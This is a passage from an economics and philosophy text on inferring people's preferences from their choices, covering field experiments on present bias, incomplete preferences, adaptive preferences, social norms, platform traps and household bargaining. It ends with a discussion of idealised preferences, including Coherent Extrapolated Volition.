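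To find out whether borrowers saw their own borrowing as a problem, the experimenters asked customers to choose between a $100 reward for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks and various amounts of money that they would receive whether or not they borrowed. Suppose a woman expects the reward to reduce her chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. She will miss the reward half the time, which lowers its value to her from $100 to $50. In 20% of cases, she gives up a loan she would otherwise have taken. These loans are worth between nothing and $100 to her, or about $50 on average, so giving them up costs her another $10. If she is time-consistent and doesn't mind risk, the reward is therefore worth $40 to her.

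A higher valuation suggests that she wants her future self to borrow less. On average, customers valued the reward at 30% more than this calculation implied, or $52 in the example. Like most people, these customers disliked risk, which should have made them value an uncertain reward at less than $40. The method is also less vulnerable to careless answers than an offer of commitment, because a careless answer can be too low as well as too high.

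From these answers, the study estimates that borrowers had an average β between 0.74 and 0.83 and believed it was between 0.76 and 0.87. They were present-biased and nearly sophisticated about it. Unlike in the example with Edna, this slight naivety has little effect in the study's model of borrowing, because the cost of repaying varies at random from one payday to the next, so a borrower who misjudges herself slightly still repays when the cost happens to be low.

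In simulations based on these estimates, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, because they mostly know what the loans will cost them. Limits on repeat borrowing help in some versions of the model by making people repay sooner, in line with their long-run preferences. A designer who thought borrowers judge their needs best when the bill arrives would have less reason to impose such limits.

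### Limits on phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used both payments and commitments to study how people use their phones. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override them on the spot. Using them was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them to the end. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

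This is better evidence of a self-control problem than a single decision to accept an unfamiliar gym contract, because participants could drop their limits once they had tried them. People who used the limits also tended to score higher on other measures of self-control problems, while people who took the gym contracts did not. Participants still underestimated their future app use by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use.

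Separately, the researchers randomly chose some participants, with or without access to the limits, to receive $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and for 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps now therefore seems to make people want them more later. Such a habit makes the effects of a self-control problem accumulate, though it isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may have learned to get more out of the apps.

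With both effects in their model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This assumes that the time limits removed the whole problem. If they removed only part of it, the true figure is higher. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more than usual.

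A person can use something too much and still be better off having it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the welfare loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 27 cents per hour of excess use. This comes to $20.3 billion a year across all American users, while estimates of individual platforms' value to their users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

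Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change their phone use, and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Optional limits suit both groups better than one rule for everybody, but people may need help to set them up. The surveys guided participants in choosing limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

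## Options that people have not ranked

When a person's choices conflict, a designer usually looks for the one that shows what she wants. There may be no such choice, because she may not have ranked the options at all. Her preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she prefers neither and does not find them equally good. (The gaps in P* are different, because they can appear even when a person has a clear ranking.)

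### The small improvement test

Suppose a student cannot choose between a career in law and one in teaching. If she found them equally good, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it. Law with an extra $500 a year is better than law without it, so it would also be better than teaching. If she is still undecided when law pays $500 more, she did not find the two careers equally good. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument.

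Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, use a general form of the same idea. Someone who is indifferent between two options should rank both the same way against every third option. Here the third option is law with the extra $500, which the student prefers to law but not to teaching.

The test does not show why she is undecided. A student who has a ranking but isn't sure what it is might also stay undecided despite the $500. So might someone who can't detect small differences, like the woman who could not taste one extra spoonful of sugar.

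### Several utility functions at once

Economists often describe incomplete preferences with a set U of utility functions instead of a single one. The person prefers x to y if and only if

u(x) > u(y) for every u in U

Suppose the student scores jobs on pay and interest. She is sure that neither counts for more than twice as much as the other, but she has no exact exchange rate between them. It is then enough to check the two extreme weightings:

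| Job | Pay | Interest | u₁ = 2 × pay + interest | u₂ = pay + 2 × interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7 | 2 | 16 | 11 |
| Law with a raise | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Teaching | 4 | 7 | 15 | 18 |
| Publishing | 5 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

Law scores higher than teaching on u₁ but lower on u₂, so she has not ranked them. The raise improves law's score on both functions, but law still scores lower than teaching on u₂. She would prefer law only if its pay score rose above 14. She does prefer teaching to publishing, even though publishing pays more, because teaching scores higher on both functions.

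### Where the gaps come from

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. She may not know how likely she is to fall ill, or she may not know how much risk she is willing to bear. Truman Bewley's model covers the first case. It uses one utility function and a set of probabilities, and she prefers a policy only if it is better under all of them. The second case needs several utility functions, an approach that goes back to a 1962 paper by Robert Aumann.

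Amartya Sen similarly distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, from "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict between values. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues take up this distinction in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022).

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Her best-known argument begins by comparing Mozart with a talentless sculptor, who is plainly less creative. She then imagines a series of slightly better sculptors, ending with Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Yet neither seems more creative, and by the small improvement argument they are not equal.

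Critics point out that a chain of small steps can also "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap. John Broome argues instead that phrases like "more creative" are vague, so there may be no definite answer about which artist is more creative. On either view, the student might learn more about law and teaching and still be unable to rank them.

### Is it irrational?

Many economists define rationality so that it requires complete preferences. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) quotes Aumann, who found this requirement "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Sen argued that a person can act sensibly without a best option, by choosing one that is not worse than any other. He used the old story of a donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. The donkey did not need to rank the haystacks, since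 eating either was better than starving.

The main objection is that other people could exploit the gaps. Suppose the student has the law job with the raise. She swaps it for teaching, which she has not ranked against it, and then swaps teaching for the law job without the raise. Each swap seemed acceptable, but she now has a worse job than she started with. If she paid a small fee for each swap and then paid to get the raise back, someone could repeat the cycle and keep taking her money, which is known as a money pump. Michael Mandler's *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* uses such sequences to distinguish unranked options from equally good ones, since only swaps between unranked options can lead to a worse one.

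She doesn't have to accept both swaps. Mandler argued in earlier work that a person with incomplete preferences can protect herself by keeping what she has unless she prefers the alternative. Every swap then takes her to something better, and because her preferences are transitive, no series of swaps can leave her worse off than at the start. She could also accept teaching but remember the raise she gave up, and so refuse the law job without it. She therefore has reason to be careful about sequences of choices, but she doesn't need to rank every option to avoid the money pump.

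If she sticks with the status quo, she will keep whichever of law or teaching she starts with. The same rule could explain why Mary reversed her choice, if Mary had not ranked the Bronze and Gold plans.

### Finding gaps in choices

No single choice can distinguish a gap from a tie, but Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that a pattern of choices may do so. Suppose we record every job the student would accept from each menu. She would accept either job from a menu of law and teaching. If we add law with a raise, she would accept that or teaching, but no longer plain law.

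This breaks even the looser version of the weak axiom. She accepts law when teaching is available, and she accepts teaching from the larger menu, so the axiom requires her to accept law there too. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom so that she has to accept law from the larger menu only if, for *every* job she accepts from that menu, she has accepted law at some time when that job was available. She never accepts law when she could have the raise, so her choices satisfy the weaker axiom, and they fit a transitive ranking that leaves law and teaching unranked against each other.

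Experimenters can ask people to name all the options they would accept. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 participants select as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to maximising a utility function, and 83% of those 100 had at least one tie between options. The analysis assumes complete preferences, so some of the ties may be between options that the participants had not ranked.

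A designer who sees only one choice at a time needs repeated observations. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat an option as acceptable if the person ever chooses it. In one of their examples, someone chooses x half the time against either y or z, but always chooses y over z. Ties can't explain this, because if x were as good as both y and z, then y and z would be equally good. But Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that a person who chooses y over x once in a hundred times has probably made a mistake. The logit choice rule gives every option some chance of being chosen, so if people follow it, this method would eventually treat all options as tied.

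### Letting people avoid a choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues let some people put off a decision. In two experiments with 282 participants, some had to pick a headset from each of 26 menus. Others could instead select "I'm not choosing now", which could cost them £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. About 35% of this group deferred at least once. Among those who could defer, 71% made fully consistent choices, compared with 57% of those who could not.

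Some of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to about 4. The difference was also larger among the most indecisive participants. Among the third who scored as most indecisive on a personality questionnaire, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they could not. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%.

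People may also defer to get more information. In the first experiment, they could try on the headsets before making a final choice. In the second, they could not, but they deferred about as often. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), which used a similar option with lotteries, allows for another motive, which is that finding the best option is too much work.

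Cettolin and Riedl instead let people leave the decision to chance. Participants made 21 choices between two urns, and could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour. The chance of winning from one urn changed by five percentage points from one choice to the next, while the other urn always held the same unknown mix of colours. Under the standard models of complete preferences, a person should be indifferent in at most one of these choices, and so should leave at most one to chance. But 48% of the 35 participants in the main analysis left at least two to chance. When a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, only 10% did.

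Some people may like to randomise. The researchers later checked this by testing whether people would pay a small amount to do it, since someone who randomises only because she has no ranking has no reason to pay. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports that about half of the people who repeatedly randomised behaved as people with incomplete preferences would. About a third seemed to like randomising, and the behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations.

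Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 online participants to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could say that they preferred one gamble, that they ranked the two the same, or that they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from their answers, ignoring any "don't know" answers, and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. Thirty-nine percent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons.

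Participants seemed to understand the difference between a gap and a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% reported a tie. They tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between very different ones. When the researchers told a new group the exact probabilities, 37% still said "don't know" at least once, so most of the gaps probably came from uncertainty about how much risk to take.

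### A newer test

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) criticise these designs. For example, people may defer a choice because they want flexibility, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could not teach the algorithm that they would rather randomise. In their own experiment, 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger. The students could mix the bets, and an equal mix guaranteed a 50% chance of winning. Someone with complete preferences might choose the equal mix to hedge against uncertainty.

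To detect hedging, the researchers also asked participants to compare each bet with known chances of winning. Participants could answer with a range, and for any chance within it, they would receive either the bet or the known chance with equal probability. Suppose a woman gives a range of 45–55% for both bets. This means she prefers an equal mix of the left bet and a 54% chance to the 54% chance itself, and the same is true of the right bet. An equal combination of these two mixes gives her a 52% chance of winning, whichever shape is larger. Someone who likes hedging should find the combination at least as good as the 54% chance, but 52% is worse, so hedging can't explain her answers.

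The students mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Their answers fitted indifference in 32% of these rounds and hedging in 38%. In the other 30% they fitted neither, which Halevy and colleagues take as a sign of incomplete preferences. The number of dimensions seemed to matter. Students were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles, but their answers ruled out both hedging and indifference more often for the rectangles (28% of rounds against 19%). Choosing between careers also involves several dimensions, but the students' only goal was the prize, so this experiment is about uncertain beliefs and not conflicting values.

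The model with several utility functions may be too restrictive, because it allows incomplete preferences but not intransitive ones. If every utility function ranks x above y and y above z, they all rank x above z. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity appear together in new data on choices under uncertainty.

### What forced choices hide

A person who has not ranked law and teaching will still name one if she has to choose, and the record will look the same as if she preferred it. If she picks each half the time, a designer using the logit rule will infer that she values them equally, and will wrongly predict that a small increase in lawyers' pay would make her choose law more often.

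Forcing a choice can also create inconsistencies. When Nielsen and Rigotti removed the "don't know" and "same" answers, violations of transitivity rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. When forced to choose, participants also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when those answers were available. Reversals were most common between options that other participants said they could not rank. If every reversal is a sign of incomplete preferences, 98% of participants had them, but that figure is probably too high, because people also make more mistakes when a comparison is hard.

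The way a designer asks for a preference can matter too. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment with two options that differed on two criteria, one of which was pollution. When people had to choose between the options, 48% picked one of them. Other people gave a value that would make the two options equally good, and only 12% of their answers favoured that same option. A designer who asked only one of these questions would still have got a definite answer.

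### Acting on a ranking with gaps

A designer can still rule out any option that is worse than another available option on every utility function. The designer should rule out publishing because teaching is better on both functions, even though the student has not ranked publishing against law. To choose between law and teaching, the designer might average the two utility functions, which gives 13.5 for law and 16.5 for teaching. But the designer would be choosing the equal weights for her.

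A designer who makes a series of changes also has to avoid the money pump. An employer could move staff from one pension plan to another that they have not ranked against it, and later to a worse version of the first plan. Neither change would go against the staff's preferences, but together they would leave them worse off. The employer should therefore compare each new plan with all the earlier ones that it could still offer.

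Keeping the options open leaves the decision to the person. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer found that people sometimes preferred to postpone choosing between a lottery and a sum of money, even when committing would have got them a slightly better version of either. But postponing can harm someone like Edna, who might never get around to deciding.

More time to think might help. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent over the course of the experiments, without any new information. They may have been working out their preferences, or they may only have settled on a rule for answering. Information is most useful when people haven't ranked the options because they are unsure of the facts. Better health statistics could help the person who doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill, but she can't learn from them how much risk she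 should be willing to bear.

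## Preferences shaped or hidden by other people

Most of the obstacles to inferring a person's preferences discussed so far come from the person herself, such as limited attention, impatience or an incomplete ranking of the options. Other people can also change what she wants or what she is willing to show. Some choices, such as a family's shopping, come from several people, so they don't directly show what any one of them wants.

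### Wanting less because less is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines these as preferences people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or at least possible.

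A girl in a village with no secondary school might say she doesn't want to stay in education. A designer who relies on such answers won't build a school, and without one the girl has little reason to change her answer. Her choices never conflict with her answer either, because she has never had the option to stay in education.

Elster, Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum all used this problem to criticise utilitarianism. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), they argued that deprivation is likely to distort how people judge their own well-being. Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had come to accept poor health, not that they were healthier,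 an interpretation that medical examinations could test.

For the girl, the most useful data would come from opening a school. If she wanted one all along, she will enrol at once. If she has other plans, she will keep refusing. If she had adapted, she may refuse at first and change her mind when she sees her friends go. Even then, the opening may have created a new wish instead of reviving an old one. The same doubt arises about machine systems that shift their users' preferences. Elster suggested checking whether the preference reverses when the option disappears again. A reversal would suggest adaptation rather than learning, since people don't usually unlearn what experience has taught them.

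Calling a preference adaptive can also be disrespectful. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, quotes a claim that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they can't make decisions about their lives. She notes that such claims have become common in stories about women in the global South. But a girl may leave school because her family can't afford it. She is then making the best of poor options, and may want an education as much as anyone.

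Khader still finds the concept useful, but she criticises only preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that don't support it, and that the person might change after scrutinising them and experiencing something better. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she argues in her 2011 book that public institutions should intervene in such cases, but through deliberation that respects people's agency.

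The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further and defends many adaptive preferences as rational. An injured runner who comes to love swimming has adapted, and nobody needs to correct her. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference. But adaptation may also shape what a person endorses, so the girl who has learned not to want school might pass this test. Khader's definition would cover her case, but it requires an account of flourishing, which a designer can't infer from anyone's choices.

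Adding the option and letting people refuse it is often easier, since the designer then doesn't have to declare anyone's preferences defective. A government that can afford a school or a clinic, but not both, still has to decide whether people's preferences are defective.

### Saying what is socially safe

The widows in Singur may also have felt ill but thought it improper to complain. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. What people say they want in public depends on what is socially acceptable, and may differ from what they want in private. A designer who relies on public statements, or on behaviour that others can see, may mistake a social norm for people's preferences.

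If most people hide the same opinion, each of them may think that hardly anyone shares it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for it in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. In a national survey of young married men, only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. From this figure alone, a designer might conclude that most husbands opposed their wives working outside the home.

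For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many of the others in their group had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

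The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. In the control group, 23% chose the service, and the information raised this by 9 percentage points. The increase came only from men who had underestimated the others' support.

This can happen without any change in what a man wants. Suppose he would gain 5 from his wife having a job, but would lose 1 for every 10% of his neighbours who disapprove. If he thinks 60% disapprove, he expects to lose 6, so he takes the gift card. If he learns that only 13% disapprove, he expects to lose 1.3, so he signs her up.

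Three to five months later, about 16% of the men who had received the information said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the control group. About 6% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The study was too small to establish whether more of the wives had found work.

The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 men. Some men saw a list of policy positions and said only how many they supported. Others did the same with a list that also included women's work. For example, if men supported 2 positions on average on the short list and 2.8 on the longer one, then 80% of them would support the added position, though nobody could tell which men they were. The actual estimate was also 80%, close to the 82%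 who agreed when asked directly.

So the men don't seem to have hidden their views in the survey. They may not have lied to their friends either, since many said they rarely discussed the subject. Men who rarely discussed it also had much larger misperceptions than men who often did. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicates the underestimation among students in Riyadh, but finds a markedly different pattern in questions about how women's work affects the family.

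A man who thinks women should be allowed to work doesn't necessarily want his own wife to. About two-thirds of the men who had received the information still took the gift card. Their choices also show what the husbands wanted, and their wives may want something else. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. 18% chose the malls. When the company first told women that 82% of young married men supported women's work, the share choosing the malls was 15 percentage points higher. An employer who used only the 18% figure would have underestimated how many women were willing to work outside the home.

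### Using what everyone else uses

Someone can sincerely choose a product and still wish it didn't exist. This matters for social media because economists often value a platform by asking users how much money they would need to give it up. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, used this approach with 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. The average values ranged from $78 to $101 a month, which suggests the platforms greatly benefit their users.

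But this question asks each user about leaving while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separate it from the question of whether users are better off because the platform exists. Let u(1, X) be a student's utility from using a free platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) her utility from staying off it. Then

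value of access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

where u(0, 0) is her utility when nobody uses the platform, which we can set to 0. Suppose that using the platform when everyone else does is worth −$10 to her, but being the only one left out is worth −$50. She would need $40 to leave alone, yet she would pay $10 for everyone to leave. Her willingness to pay for access has the wrong sign as a measure of whether the platform is good for her. If being left out became even worse, she would appear to value the platform more.

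Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. To test whether it exists, they asked American college students to choose between keeping their accounts and deactivating them for four weeks, at various payments. The table shows the average payment users needed. A minus sign means they would pay instead.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| To leave when other students have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
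| For all participating students to leave | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share of users who would pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share of non-users who would pay for all to leave | 83% | 56% |

In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), users most often cited fear of missing out as their reason for staying on a platform they wished everyone would leave. For comparison, the researchers asked about map apps, where being left out should matter less. Students put a large positive value on these even when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike of technology companies or phones can't explain the results.

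The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median Instagram user would have had to be paid $10 to agree to everyone leaving, so more than half seem to benefit from Instagram's existence. However, when asked, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 33% of TikTok users. This question was hypothetical and covered the whole world instead of one campus, but the answers make it hard to say which platform is the worse trap.

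The sample and the incentives also have problems. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. The researchers promised a mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, which never happened. On average, participants in the Instagram experiment thought there was a 45% chance that it would.

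Helping students leave together won't necessarily solve the problem. Even when the other students had an offer to leave, about 70% of users wanted to be paid to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may like being among the few who still have access. If so, a voluntary pact would tend to fail, because each student would be tempted to return once the others had left.

### Choices that several people make together

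A group can also make inconsistent choices when every member is consistent. Suppose three friends rank their options for a holiday:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Beach | City | Mountains |
| Ben | City | Mountains | Beach |
| Cara | Mountains | Beach | City |

If Ana, Ben and Cara vote on two options at a time, a majority chooses the beach over the city (Ana and Cara), the city over the mountains (Ana and Ben), and the mountains over the beach (Ben and Cara), so the majority's choices form a cycle.

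The result now depends on the order of the votes. If the friends first decide between the beach and the city, the beach wins and then loses to the mountains. If they start with the city and the mountains, they end up at the beach, and if they start with the mountains and the beach, they end up in the city. A designer who treats the group as one person would see a framing effect and might look for a bias, though nobody has made a mistake. A record of each friend's votes would explain the cycle but would not determine where they should go. The same difficulty arises when a machine learning system combines the judgements of several raters.

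Often the designer has no such record. A family's shopping receipt, for example, shows what the household bought but not who wanted it. Economists traditionally treated a household as a single chooser with one utility function. *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions* (Chiappori and Mazzocco, 2017) explains that under this assumption only the household's total income matters, so a government could pay a benefit to either spouse with the same effect. But *Income and Outcomes* (Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues, 1994) found that how much childless Canadian couples spent on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes.

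Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model instead gives each member their own preferences. It assumes that the household is efficient, meaning that it couldn't afford anything else that would make one member better off without making another worse off. A couple then behaves as if it maximised

μU₁ + (1 − μ)U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the partners' utilities and μ is the first partner's bargaining power. Because μ can change with prices and incomes, the couple's purchases may look inconsistent even if both partners have stable preferences. If one partner decides everything, the purchases will look consistent, but they will reveal only that partner's preferences.

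Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, find that a designer generally cannot recover each household member's preferences from the household's total purchases, even after seeing those purchases at every possible set of prices, because infinitely many combinations of preferences and bargaining power fit the same purchases. But the designer can usually recover them if each member is the only consumer of at least one good. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, require only that each member abstain from at least one good, which for a couple is the same condition.

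A hypothetical example shows why such goods help. A couple spends $100 a week, with $30 going to the wife's clothes, $10 to the husband's and $60 to food. The wife might control $60 of the total and spend half of it on her clothes, or control $40 and spend three-quarters. Suppose a new divorce law strengthens the husband's position without changing the couple's income or preferences. Spending on her clothes falls to $20 and on his rises to $15.

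Her clothes lost $10 and his gained $5 from the same transfer of money between them. If each partner always spends a fixed fraction of their own money on clothes, her fraction must therefore be twice his. Call his fraction b and her original budget ρ, so that

2b × ρ = 30 and b × (100 − ρ) = 10

These equations give b = 0.25 and ρ = 60. So she originally controlled $60 and spent half on clothes, while he controlled $40 and spent a quarter on clothes. The designer can also work out that the law moved $20 a week from her to him.

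Economists call something like the divorce law a distribution factor, because it affects bargaining power but not preferences or the budget. This example was easy to solve because it assumed fixed fractions. Without such an assumption, a designer may not learn exactly how much money each partner controls, but Chiappori and Ekeland show that the designer can still work out whether a change in prices or income makes each partner better or worse off.

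The other assumptions can also fail, and households may be inefficient. In rural Burkina Faso, Christopher Udry found that families farmed women's plots less intensively than similar plots that men controlled, so they could probably have grown more by moving labour or fertiliser between plots. The model allows a husband to care how happy his wife is, but the method works less well if he cares how she dresses, because spending on her clothes would then partly reflect his preferences.

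Another way to identify preferences is to assume that people in couples want the same things as single people, whose purchases are easier to interpret. *It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) tests whether couples' purchases are consistent with each partner having the preferences of some single person, and rejects the assumption in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. Preferences may change when people form a couple, or those who form couples may already differ from those who stay single.

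Even a correct estimate of how a couple divides its money doesn't fully show how well off each partner is. Chiappori and Costas Meghir point out that such an estimate leaves out shared goods and the way the couple divides paid work, housework and leisure. A wife who controls half the money but does all the housework may be much worse off than her husband.

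## Whether there is a true preference to recover

Separating a wife's preferences from her husband's makes sense only if each of them has preferences. Most methods for correcting mistakes similarly assume that each person has a single ranking behind her conflicting choices, which she would reveal if nothing interfered. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't reveal such a ranking, and several economists and philosophers doubt that one exists.

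### What people would want if they knew everything

The usual way to define a true preference is by idealisation. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought welfare depended on the idealised preferences.

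This definition works well when someone is missing a single fact. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine but did not want to die, so we can tell that she would not have drunk it if she had known.

Full information about a whole way of life is harder to imagine. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised this objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Suppose a woman is choosing between life in a convent and life as a touring musician. To be fully informed, she would have to know what each life is like from the inside, but living either one would change what she notices and cares about. After years on tour, for example, she might find the convent empty. There may be no single point of view from which she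 could appreciate both lives. Even if there were, a woman who had lived every possible life might be so unlike the real one that it isn't clear why her preferences should count.

Peter Railton proposed asking what the idealised person would want for her ordinary self, instead of for her idealised self. This deals with some odd cases, such as an all-knowing person who has no use for books, but it leaves open which idealised version of the person to ask.

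Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version of idealisation for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest case, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should similarly work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act only where these wishes agree. He expected trouble if small changes in the extrapolation led to very different results, or if people would not recognise their extrapolated wishes even after an explanation.

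Rosati's objection suggests that such trouble would be common. If the convent and the tour lead one woman to opposite conclusions, an AI that waits for agreement has no answer even for her. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they themselves would want, but what they want may depend on when and how the AI asks.

### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

Behavioural economists usually idealise less than this and try only to remove particular errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that even this modest version assumes too much.

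They accept that some errors are clear. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because we can safely assume she would rather pay less. They contrast this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. A likely explanation is that losing a mug attracts more attention than gaining one, but this doesn't show that either figure is the right one.

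An economist who tries to find the right figure anyway treats the student as a rational agent with a complete and consistent ranking, inside a faulty psychological shell that distorts it. Infante and colleagues object that psychologists have found no such agent. We can explain why shoppers buy whatever a shop displays prominently by showing how the display directs their attention and how attention affects the weight they give to each feature of a product, and calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to that explanation.

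The slow, reflective kind of thinking that Kahneman calls System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1, and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a full ranking by itself. This is a reason not to identify the agent with System 2, as some economists might.

Infante and colleagues also offer a thought experiment in which Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Another character, SuperReasoner, has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But these facts may not settle how much health a given pleasure is worth. If they don't, he has not ranked the cake against the fruit, and he breaks no rule of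 reasoning by taking whichever is in front.

A preference that the imaginary SuperReasoner makes up to fill a gap in Joe's ranking is not one hidden inside the real Joe, even if a truly rational person must rank everything.

This argument convinces me that removing errors need not leave a ranking behind. It doesn't show that people never have one, and most of the employees in Goldin and Reck's pension data seem to have been consistent choosers.

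Hausman suggested that Joe's regrets could reveal what he really wants. If Joe cares about his health and regrets eating cake, he seems to prefer fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, reply that his regrets depend on the context too. When Joe looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. If he hadn't brought enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. He values his health and his resolutions, but also small pleasures and a bit of spontaneity, and how much each matters to him depends on what he is thinking about. Asking him which Joe is the real one doesn't help, because his answer may depend on that too.

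### The dispute over "as judged by themselves"

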